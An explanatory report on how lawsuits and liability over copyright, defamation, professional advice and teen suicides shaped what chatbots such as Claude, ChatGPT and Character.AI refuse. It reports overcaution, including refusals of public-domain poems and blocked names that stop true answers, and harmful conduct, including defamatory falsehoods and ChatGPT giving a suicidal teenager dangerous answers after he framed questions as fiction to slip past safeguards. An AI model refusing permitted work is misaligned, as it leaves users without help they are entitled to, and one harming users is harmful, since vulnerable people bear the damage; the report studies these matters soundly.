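Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies react, because people remember the ones where a company did. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt at a more systematic collection. It reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot had misbehaved and the conversation, or a large part of it, was public. It then examined what harm each incident did to the organisation that deployed the chatbot.

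Reputational damage was the main harm in 87% of the incidents, legal liability in a little over 10%, and financial loss in only two incidents. If companies respond to whatever hurts them most, this suggests they respond mostly to bad press.

But the method almost guarantees such a result. The researchers could include an incident only if someone had published the conversation, and an embarrassing conversation damages a company's reputation mainly when it is published. Suppose companies have 100 failures that mainly threaten their reputation and 100 that mainly risk a lawsuit. If half of the first group becomes public but only 5 of the second, because companies settle the rest quietly, then 50 of the 55 public failures (91%) are reputational, although the true share is 50%. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also counted each incident only under its most serious consequence,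 so they left out any legal risk that came with a larger embarrassment.

By their count, the organisation made no operational change in 69% of the incidents, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Some organisations may have fixed a problem without telling anyone, so the true share of changes could be higher. Even so, a story probably has to be much bigger than average to change a rule. When organisations did act, they shut the system down in nearly two out of five cases, which is more like Google's pause than a careful revision.

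The sample has other limits as evidence about refusals. Many of the chatbots belonged to businesses such as the delivery company DPD, which would lose much less by switching off a customer service bot than OpenAI would by switching off ChatGPT. The most common problem was false information, which appeared in more than a third of cases, and a stricter refusal policy often wouldn't have prevented it.

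Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether ready-made filters, which a company can install quickly, would have caught the failures. They ran ten moderation systems on the 68 conversations and on corrected versions in which the chatbot behaved properly. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 12% of the bad conversations and wrongly flagged none of the corrected ones, so installing it after a scandal would have fixed very little. LLM Guard, a stricter product, caught 76% but also flagged 40% of the corrected ones, so it would have created many false refusals. General-purpose models did much better when given a written description of each hazard. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 90% of the failures and wrongly flagged 8% of the corrected conversations. Newer models are considerably more capable, so a company that responds to a scandal with a crude block in 2026 probably has better options.

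## Which refusals did copyright, defamation and professional-advice law produce?

Regulators and reporters were both pressing X in the same two weeks, so the Grok case can't show what the law achieves by itself. Deaths linked to chatbots are even harder to interpret, because they tend to bring press coverage, legal liability and concerns about risk all at once. Copyright, defamation and professional advice show the effect of liability more clearly. For example, a chatbot's refusal to print song lyrics seldom makes headlines, and the lyrics are unlikely to harm readers. If a model refuses to print them anyway, and its refusals follow legal categories such as the year of publication, the law is the most likely reason.

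### When is a company liable for what its model writes?

In the United States, anyone who publishes a false and damaging statement about a person risks a lawsuit for defamation. Websites have a strong defence when one of their users wrote the statement. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat a site as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta. AOL used this defence successfully in 1997 in a case over defamatory posts, and Facebook did so in 2020 in a case related to terrorism (Fortune, 2025).

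A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is hard to say who the other provider would be. A site can lose its protection if it "materially contributes" to unlawful content. The best-known example is Roommates.com, which required users to disclose legally protected characteristics through a drop-down menu before they could use the site, according to a commentary in the Daily Journal. A company whose model writes the entire statement seems to contribute far more than Roommates.com did. Reason reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't cover chatbots.

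AI companies can still argue that Section 230 protects some output, such as a summary of a user's restaurant review, because the model is reworking somebody else's words. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, notes that such output can blur the line between publishing and creating. Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, points out that courts disagree even about algorithms that only recommend users' posts. According to the Daily Journal commentary, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to a chatbot's own statements as of February 2026. The law is clearer on copyright claims, which Section 230 does not cover.

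In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims that linked two publishers to scams. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. Techdirt reports that the court held Google directly liable because it treated the summary as Google's own content, unlike a list of links. European Union law conditionally protects companies that host their users' content, but that is little help to a company that a court regards as the author.

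### What a lawsuit costs

American copyright owners can ask for up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work without proving that they lost money. For the 499 songs in the oldest music lawsuit against Anthropic, that comes to about $75 million. The same publishers' second lawsuit covers more than 20,000 works, or at least $3 billion at the same rate. A judge dismissed the claims in that case on 4 November 2026 but let the publishers try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Sony and Warner Chappell, which sued at the end of August, want up to $25,000 more each time Anthropic removed copyright information from a work, according to *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026).

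A court order can hurt a company more than damages, because it can restrict the product itself. Lawsuits also force companies to disclose documents, which can turn a liability case into a press scandal. In summer 2026 Anthropic faced a public backlash over "Project Panama", a plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world", which Hong traces to a filing in a lawsuit by authors. Section 230 is valuable partly because it can end a case before anyone has to hand over documents.

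Insurance would normally reduce these costs, but insurers are starting to exclude generative AI from their policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard exclusions for it to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims that they injured people or damaged property. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who saw a growing number of insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reports that their use was spreading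 by October.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A pharmacy that can't insure its chatbot's answers has a reason to restrict what the chatbot will answer. The developers' own insurance is also limited. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One person said the actual figure was lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion, five times the maximum reported for OpenAI's cover.

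### Song lyrics

Copying song lyrics without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The main American exception is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market. In October 2023 Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics and for letting it reproduce them. They asked the court to order "effective guardrails", meaning filters and other measures to keep the lyrics out of Claude's answers.

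On 30 December 2024 Anthropic agreed with the publishers to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to future models. Judge Eumi Lee had strongly recommended this at a hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). The agreement prevented Anthropic from dropping an existing refusal but did not create a new one. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024) noted that the publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training on unauthorised copies of the lyrics remained open. Tech Policy Press called the deal a temporary truce that kept the judge from imposing an injunction.

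The publishers and Anthropic disagree about why the company had this refusal. The publishers say that Anthropic added guardrails only after they sued. They also quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. Both sides are trying to win a case, but if the publishers quote Amodei fairly, his reason is the law itself, and Anthropic's own account is consistent with its having strengthened the guardrails after the lawsuit.

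An effective filter on lyrics protects Anthropic from more than damages for the lyrics themselves. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled, in a case brought by authors, that training Claude on books was fair use. The music publishers say their case is different because the authors showed no infringing output. Any lyrics that Claude reproduces therefore help the publishers argue against Anthropic's defence of its training, which covers billions of copyrighted works.

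Yet a filter can also be used as evidence against the company that built it. In October 2025 Judge Lee revived claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement. She found it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The guardrails helped the publishers' case, Complete Music Update reported, because a company would be unlikely to build a lyrics filter without knowing that users could get lyrics from its model. The publishers dropped these claims in April 2026, according to Anthropic. The ruling still gave companies a reason to worry that fixing a problem would look like admitting they knew about it.

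At an October 2026 hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Anthropic had meanwhile made its refusals much stricter. The *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), dated 1 September, tells the model not to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. It rules out a single chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and presents as her own song. Once Claude has refused a request, it should also refuse reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Claude also should not draw well-known characters. In one example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead.

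The software developer Simon Willison compared this prompt with its predecessor and found that the section on lyrics was new. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) doubts that its appearance within days of the news of the Sony and Warner lawsuit was a coincidence. The subject matches closely, but Reuters had reported the lawsuit only the day before the date on the prompt. Anthropic could hardly have written and tested such detailed rules overnight, and they arrived with a new model, when prompts usually change anyway, so the music cases already under way are a better explanation.

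The music publishers were suing over songs, so their lawsuit does not fully explain the ban on characters. Willison suggests that Claude may have become good enough at drawing with code for copying them to matter. If so, the model's improvement created a new legal risk, and Anthropic acted before anyone sued over the drawings.

### Text that nobody owns

Under the prompt, Claude may still recite lyrics and poems first published before 1929. American copyright in works of that age lasts 95 years, so works published in 1929 became free to copy at the start of 2025, and those from 1930 at the start of 2026. The prompt's cutoff is therefore two years out of date. A novelist may print a poem from 1930 at the front of her book without permission, but Claude is instructed not to reproduce it for her. Claude should also decline if it is unsure of the date, whatever she tells it. The exception mentions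 only lyrics and poems, so on a literal reading Claude should also refuse to reproduce a paragraph of Dickens, though it may not apply the rule that way.

Anthropic also runs a separate filter that can stop an answer. Anthropic's help page *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that these blocks generally come from efforts to stop Claude from repeating existing material. They "do not reflect Anthropic's judgments about the propriety of any content", and they sometimes affect people who weren't trying to copy anything. In September 2026 a user complained on the forum Hacker News that Claude had blocked a book of poetry. According to The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), another user replied that the book had been in the American public domain since 1 January. Forum posts can't establish what happened, but Anthropic's published rule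 would lead to the same refusal for any poem from 1930.

These false refusals are good evidence of a legal motive. A poem from 1930 is no more dangerous than one from 1928, so a safety researcher would have no reason to treat them differently. However, Anthropic applies one cut-off everywhere, presumably for simplicity, although copyright terms vary by country. The rule can therefore be too strict or too lax, depending on the country. For example, it lets Claude recite Bertolt Brecht's songs for *The Threepenny Opera* in German to a user in Berlin, because Brecht published them in 1928. But German copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and Brecht died in 1956, so the songs remain protected there until the end of 2026.

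GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). European copyright law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception covered neither memorising lyrics inside a model nor reproducing them in an answer, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*.

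The two companies' cases differ most on the user's liability. Anthropic argues in California that whoever types the prompt is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. Perplexity, an AI search company, has likewise blamed "atypical usage" in a copyright case, Bloomberg Government reports. The Munich court held that a simple prompt does not transfer liability to the user, according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. If that view prevails, a company can't protect itself in Germany by writing stricter terms of use, and has to change what the model outputs.

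It is less clear whether the ruling changed ChatGPT. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, already included a request for full song lyrics as an example of something to decline, six months before GEMA sued. The model evidently did not always follow the rule. The European Audiovisual Observatory said the judgment was not yet final and expected OpenAI to appeal, so the company may also have had little reason to announce a change.

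### Names that ChatGPT would not print

A person who sues for defamation in the United States must generally show that the statement was false, that it damaged their reputation and that the publisher was at fault. If the person is a public figure, they must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Models generate false statements without anyone at the company knowing, which makes fault hard to prove.

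Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was false and never published it. OpenAI won in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong. She also found no fault on OpenAI's part and no damages that Walters could recover. OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. OpenAI could win without that defence, and losing on that point would have hurt it in later cases.

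*Walters* gave companies a reason to display warnings, but little reason to refuse questions about people. A later case may be less favorable to them. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over Bard, an earlier version of its chatbot, which had allegedly accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the newer questions for later. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. The judge refused to dismiss even that claim before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

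By late 2024, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from printing certain names. Users noticed that it broke off with an error message whenever it was about to print one. The blocked names included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal when he was a whistleblower. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged a further name, David Mayer, by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon print it again.

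Defamation law explains this pattern quite well. Once Hood had complained, OpenAI could no longer say it didn't know about the false statement, and repeating it would have been much harder to defend. Blocking his name removed that risk, whereas retraining the model might not have. The block did not protect the many other people about whom ChatGPT might make false statements. It also stopped the model from stating true facts about Hood, or from helping an unrelated Brian Hood with his CV.

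The evidence is weaker than for lyrics. OpenAI did not publish the list or explain most of the names on it, and newspapers had covered both Hood's and Turley's complaints. But a company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little to gain from an unexplained error message, which itself attracted a good deal of press coverage. The list also included Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, which suggests that privacy law accounted for some of the entries.

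### Medical and legal advice

American states restrict who may practise law or medicine, but they disagree on what practising law means. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer of a misdemeanour for publishing a bestselling book on estate planning, but a higher court later overturned the conviction on free speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court allowed LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, to keep operating there because it only filled in forms with its customers' answers. A chatbot that drafts a contract from a short description does more than that, and each state can decide whether to allow it.

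OpenAI responded to this uncertainty with an October 2025 rule against users seeking tailored advice without a professional, but ChatGPT still drafted contracts as before. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would still help people understand legal and health information.

The new wording could still be useful in court. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract in which one side agrees to give legal advice. Terms that disclaim any such agreement make the claim harder. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, suggested that OpenAI could even sue the user for breaking its terms, though he doubted that anyone could yet say whether the wording would work. He thought it would mostly hurt people who represent themselves in court, since they would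 keep using ChatGPT for advice anyway.

OpenAI still faced a lawsuit over medical advice. In July 2026, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported on a man who claims that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

Anthropic's system prompt goes slightly further than OpenAI's wording because it affects the answer. On legal and financial questions, Claude should give the facts someone needs to decide, rather than a confident recommendation, and mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. A tenant who asks whether to sue her landlord should still get an explanation of the law, but perhaps not a plain "yes".

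Companies probably refuse lyrics but answer legal questions partly because of what customers want. Many people pay for a chatbot that can read a lease or explain a blood test, and few would cancel because it won't recite a chorus. Warnings can also reduce liability for wrong answers, but not for copied lyrics. A notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped OpenAI defeat Walters's defamation claim, and a notice that it isn't a lawyer may help against a malpractice claim, because both affect how far a reader can reasonably rely on the answer. To avoid liability for lyrics, a company must buy a licence, win on fair use or stop the model from printing them.

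## Did lawsuits over suicide and harm to minors change what chatbots refuse?

Since October 2024, dozens of families and users have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over suicides and other harm. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is a poor answer to such claims. Both companies then restricted what their chatbots would discuss with teenagers, but reporters and politicians were also pressing them over the same deaths, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

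### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The families mostly make three claims. Defective design means the product is unreasonably dangerous because of how the company built it. A family might point to a chatbot that keeps responding as usual after its filters have flagged hundreds of messages about suicide. Failure to warn means the company didn't tell users or parents about a danger it knew of or should have known of. Negligence means the company took less care than a reasonable company would have.

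State attorneys general mainly bring deception claims, arguing that a company broke consumer protection law by telling parents its chatbot was safe when it was not. A state can usually win such a case without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

A company can respond to a deception claim by advertising more modestly, and to a failure-to-warn claim by adding a warning. Claims of defective design and negligence put more direct pressure on it to change the chatbot. Defective design is in one respect easier to prove than negligence, because under strict product liability a family doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

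Strict liability applies to products but not to services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are product defects.

### What courts have decided

Megan Garcia brought the first major case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to Character.AI characters, including one based on *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology.

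Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. She also let the claims against Google go ahead.

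The judge also had to decide whether the app was a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the law doesn't usually treat ideas and expressions as products. She allowed product claims about the design of the app but not about the ideas in its conversations. Under that approach, a company faces more legal risk for failing to check ages than for any one sentence its chatbot writes. This may help explain why companies responded with age checks and parental controls as well as new refusals.

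The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, thinks the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was wrong. FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. No higher court ruled on the question, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms.

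Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. A San Francisco court grouped it with eleven others in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and by December the group had grown to 33. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a different case about two deaths, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. These rulings determine where and whether the cases can proceed but leave open whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death, so OpenAI changed its chatbot while its liability was still uncertain.

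### OpenAI's self-harm rules before the Raine lawsuit

The Raines accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on suicide twice before Adam died. Their lawyers rely on published documents, so readers can compare OpenAI's wording with the family's account of it.

| Date | What OpenAI wrote | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2022** | Give a refusal such as "I can't answer that" | This was a clear rule against discussing self-harm |
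| **May 2024** | Do not encourage or enable self-harm, and do not change or quit the conversation | OpenAI dropped the refusal to keep users engaged |
| **February 2025** | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm | OpenAI weakened the ban on encouraging self-harm |

The family's account may oversimplify the 2022 rule. Fortune (2023) quoted other categories from the same guidelines, such as content that "promotes or glorifies violence". If OpenAI defined self-harm in the same way, the refusal was meant for requests that promoted self-harm, not necessarily for a user who said she wanted to die.

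In May 2024, OpenAI did replace a stock refusal with instructions to keep talking, encourage the user to seek support, and offer crisis resources. The *News Alert* (2025) announcing the family's amended complaint leaves out the last two instructions and stresses that OpenAI published the new rule five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was a first draft that the company said it had "not yet used" in that form. GPT-4o could not have learned the rule from the published text, though it may have learned it from older internal instructions, on which OpenAI had based parts of the draft.

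The claim about February 2025 is weaker. According to the *News Alert*, OpenAI reduced its ban on encouraging self-harm to a duty to "take care". But The Verge reported at the time that the model would not encourage self-harm under the new document. OpenAI also used self-harm instructions as an example of a request that might cause harm. OpenAI did treat suicide as a risky situation to handle with care instead of listing it as prohibited content. A model trained on that distinction might talk for longer, but the distinction doesn't permit it to discuss methods.

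The family also points to Adam's growing use of ChatGPT. By its count, he had a few dozen chats a day in January, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, of which 17% did. Chats with such language therefore rose from roughly one a day, or fewer, to about 51. These figures support the claim that OpenAI should have intervened, but they are poor evidence that the February revision caused the increase. A written rule can take months to affect the model, and a boy whose condition was getting worse would probably have talked about suicide more often anyway.

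### Did OpenAI want to keep users talking?

The Raines allege that OpenAI made both changes to get people to use the product more, and that it cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o before a competing Google model. They infer this from the wording and the timing. The *News Alert* quotes no internal message in which anyone at OpenAI gives that reason.

OpenAI gave other reasons for the February revision, describing it in a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) as a commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. Those reasons explain the general loosening but not the treatment of suicide. OpenAI may have told the model to stay in the conversation because it wanted to keep users or because it believed that abandoning a suicidal person is dangerous, and either motive would lead to nearly the same wording. Internal messages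 could settle the question if the court makes OpenAI hand them over.

In November 2025 OpenAI responded to the lawsuit, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. The family says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, Ars Technica reported. Both counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to help and still give dangerous answers in between.

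### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to comply when someone wanted to hurt themselves, but to acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. It also admitted that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls.

OpenAI introduced the parental controls on 29 September. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. On 16 September OpenAI had also announced an age-prediction system, which estimates from a person's behaviour and account details whether they are under 18. It began using the system widely in January 2026. ChatGPT will refuse some requests it should allow from adults whom the system mistakes for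 teenagers, until they verify their age.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing, but would help an adult write a story that depicted a suicide. The restriction on fiction closely fits the Raine case, in which, according to the complaint, Adam got past safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story. In December, OpenAI added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encourage them to seek support from people they know.

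OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT answers adults in distress. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped the company define good answers, write examples and grade the results. After an update on 3 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that undesirable answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in ordinary use. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the new model met the standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

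These figures measure how well the model followed OpenAI's definition of a good answer, not whether fewer people harmed themselves. Even that definition was uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of the answers. The remaining failures could still affect many people, since OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

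The *News Alert* treats another of Altman's figures as an admission. He said in an interview that perhaps 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT before killing themselves. He estimated this by assuming that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that a tenth of them use ChatGPT. The figure wasn't a count from OpenAI's data, and it doesn't imply that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

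OpenAI published a new Model Spec on 27 October, five days after the date set for the amended complaint. OpenAI extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. It also replaced "refusal or extra caution" with "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion gives whatever part of an answer is safe. The amended complaint can't have caused the main changes, because OpenAI had already made them on 3 October.

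### Is it safer to refuse?

The Raines treat the old refusal rule as the safe one, but clinical research suggests that a chatbot should refuse some requests from a suicidal person and still talk to them.

High school students who were asked about suicide in a survey were no more distressed or suicidal two days later than students who weren't asked, Gould and colleagues (2005) found in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*. They were testing the common worry that discussing suicide will encourage it. The study surveyed 2,342 American students and randomly chose which of them would get the questions about suicide. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who got the questions appeared less distressed than those who didn't.

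*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined studies of what happened after news reports of celebrity suicides. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Although a chatbot answers one person rather than a newspaper's whole readership, the finding supports withholding information about methods, even from someone who seems calm.

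"I can't answer that" is a sensible reply to a question about suicide methods, but a suicidal person who says "I don't want to be here any more" and gets only a stock refusal may stop asking for help. Anthropic apparently reached a similar view. When it let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, so this doesn't rule out a commercial motive for keeping users in the conversation, but it makes OpenAI's instruction to stay look less unusual.

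The research doesn't show that months of conversation with a chatbot are safe. Gould and colleagues studied the effects of a single survey, and a crisis counsellor talks to someone for perhaps an hour and can call for help. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable may replace the people who could intervene. The best policy on this evidence is probably to keep talking, withhold information about suicide methods and try hard to involve another person. OpenAI's written rules have been close to that since 2024, and the Raines' more convincing complaint is that ChatGPT did not follow them.

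### How Character.AI came to exclude minors

Character.AI responded to lawsuits in stages. In October 2024, when Garcia sued, it announced changes to reduce sensitive and suggestive content for minors, along with a reminder after an hour of use. It had also added a pop-up directing users who typed certain phrases to a suicide prevention line. On 9 December two Texas families sued, and three days later the company announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. It added reports for parents in March 2025.

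Three more families sued in September 2025. On 29 October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit such chat to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters.

In the announcement, the company explained that it had seen "recent news reports raising questions" and had received "questions from regulators" about what teenagers might encounter. It added that open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Few AI companies have acknowledged outside pressure so directly in writing. The company did not mention the lawsuits, but it was defending several of them and had good reason not to say that they had changed its product.

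The reference to content controls also matters, because a better filter can't remove the danger if it lies in forming an attachment to a chatbot. In that case, excluding minors altogether makes sense. The company may have reached that conclusion from evidence, although it did not publish a study supporting it. It also had fairly little to lose, because by its own estimate under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. OpenAI would lose much more by excluding teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework.

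Character.AI's changes in 2024 are unlikely to have followed the lawsuits by coincidence. If the company normally announced a protection for teenagers every 90 days, the chance of an announcement within 3 days after a given lawsuit would be about 3%. The chance of this happening after both the October and December suits would be about one in a thousand. The company was therefore almost certainly responding to the suits or to the coverage of them.

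### States, regulators and new laws

New York and California have turned some of these protections into legal duties. Since 5 November 2025, New York has required AI companion companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies to have a published procedure for preventing suicidal content. For users they know to be minors, companies must also take measures against sexually explicit material and give reminders every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

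California's duties towards minors apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives companies some reason not to estimate their users' ages. OpenAI introduced age prediction anyway, and did so well beyond California and New York, which suggests that the two states' laws were not its only reason.

State lawsuits came later, with Florida suing OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. All but Arizona had Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints shared lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single shared argument than to eight independent investigations. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They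 also accuse it of helping users plan violence, a subject on which OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's answers in October.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November and asked for at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The state says that users can easily bypass ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger protections that OpenAI introduced in August, and that the teen version did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading" and says that no system can be perfect.

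California had sued two days earlier, but the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes that case as being about cybersecurity incidents. The suit is therefore not evidence of legal pressure over self-harm.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. CBS News reported that in October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a broader inquiry that covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena doesn't require a company to make its chatbot refuse anything, but it gives the company a reason to fix known failures before handing over its records.

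A lawsuit that began in October 2026 can't have caused protections introduced in 2025, though OpenAI could foresee such suits. On 5 September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about the deaths while reviewing its plan to restructure. They could have obstructed that plan, which gave them more immediate influence than a family whose case might take years.

The protections may still be inadequate. One of the 33 coordinated suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, six months after the update that OpenAI had measured. He had used ChatGPT since he was about 12. According to Focal News, his family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in discussions of Stoic philosophy and helped him schedule posts to appear after he died. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT was still giving a teenager harmful answers months after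 OpenAI had written rules against them.

### Did the lawsuits or the coverage come first?

In the Raine case, the family filed its complaint, the New York Times published its story and OpenAI posted a response all on 26 August 2025. The story drew heavily on the family's account and Adam's conversations, so it had the same source as the lawsuit. Unless reporters had warned OpenAI earlier, it had hours to write its post, and it could not have designed everything it described in that time.

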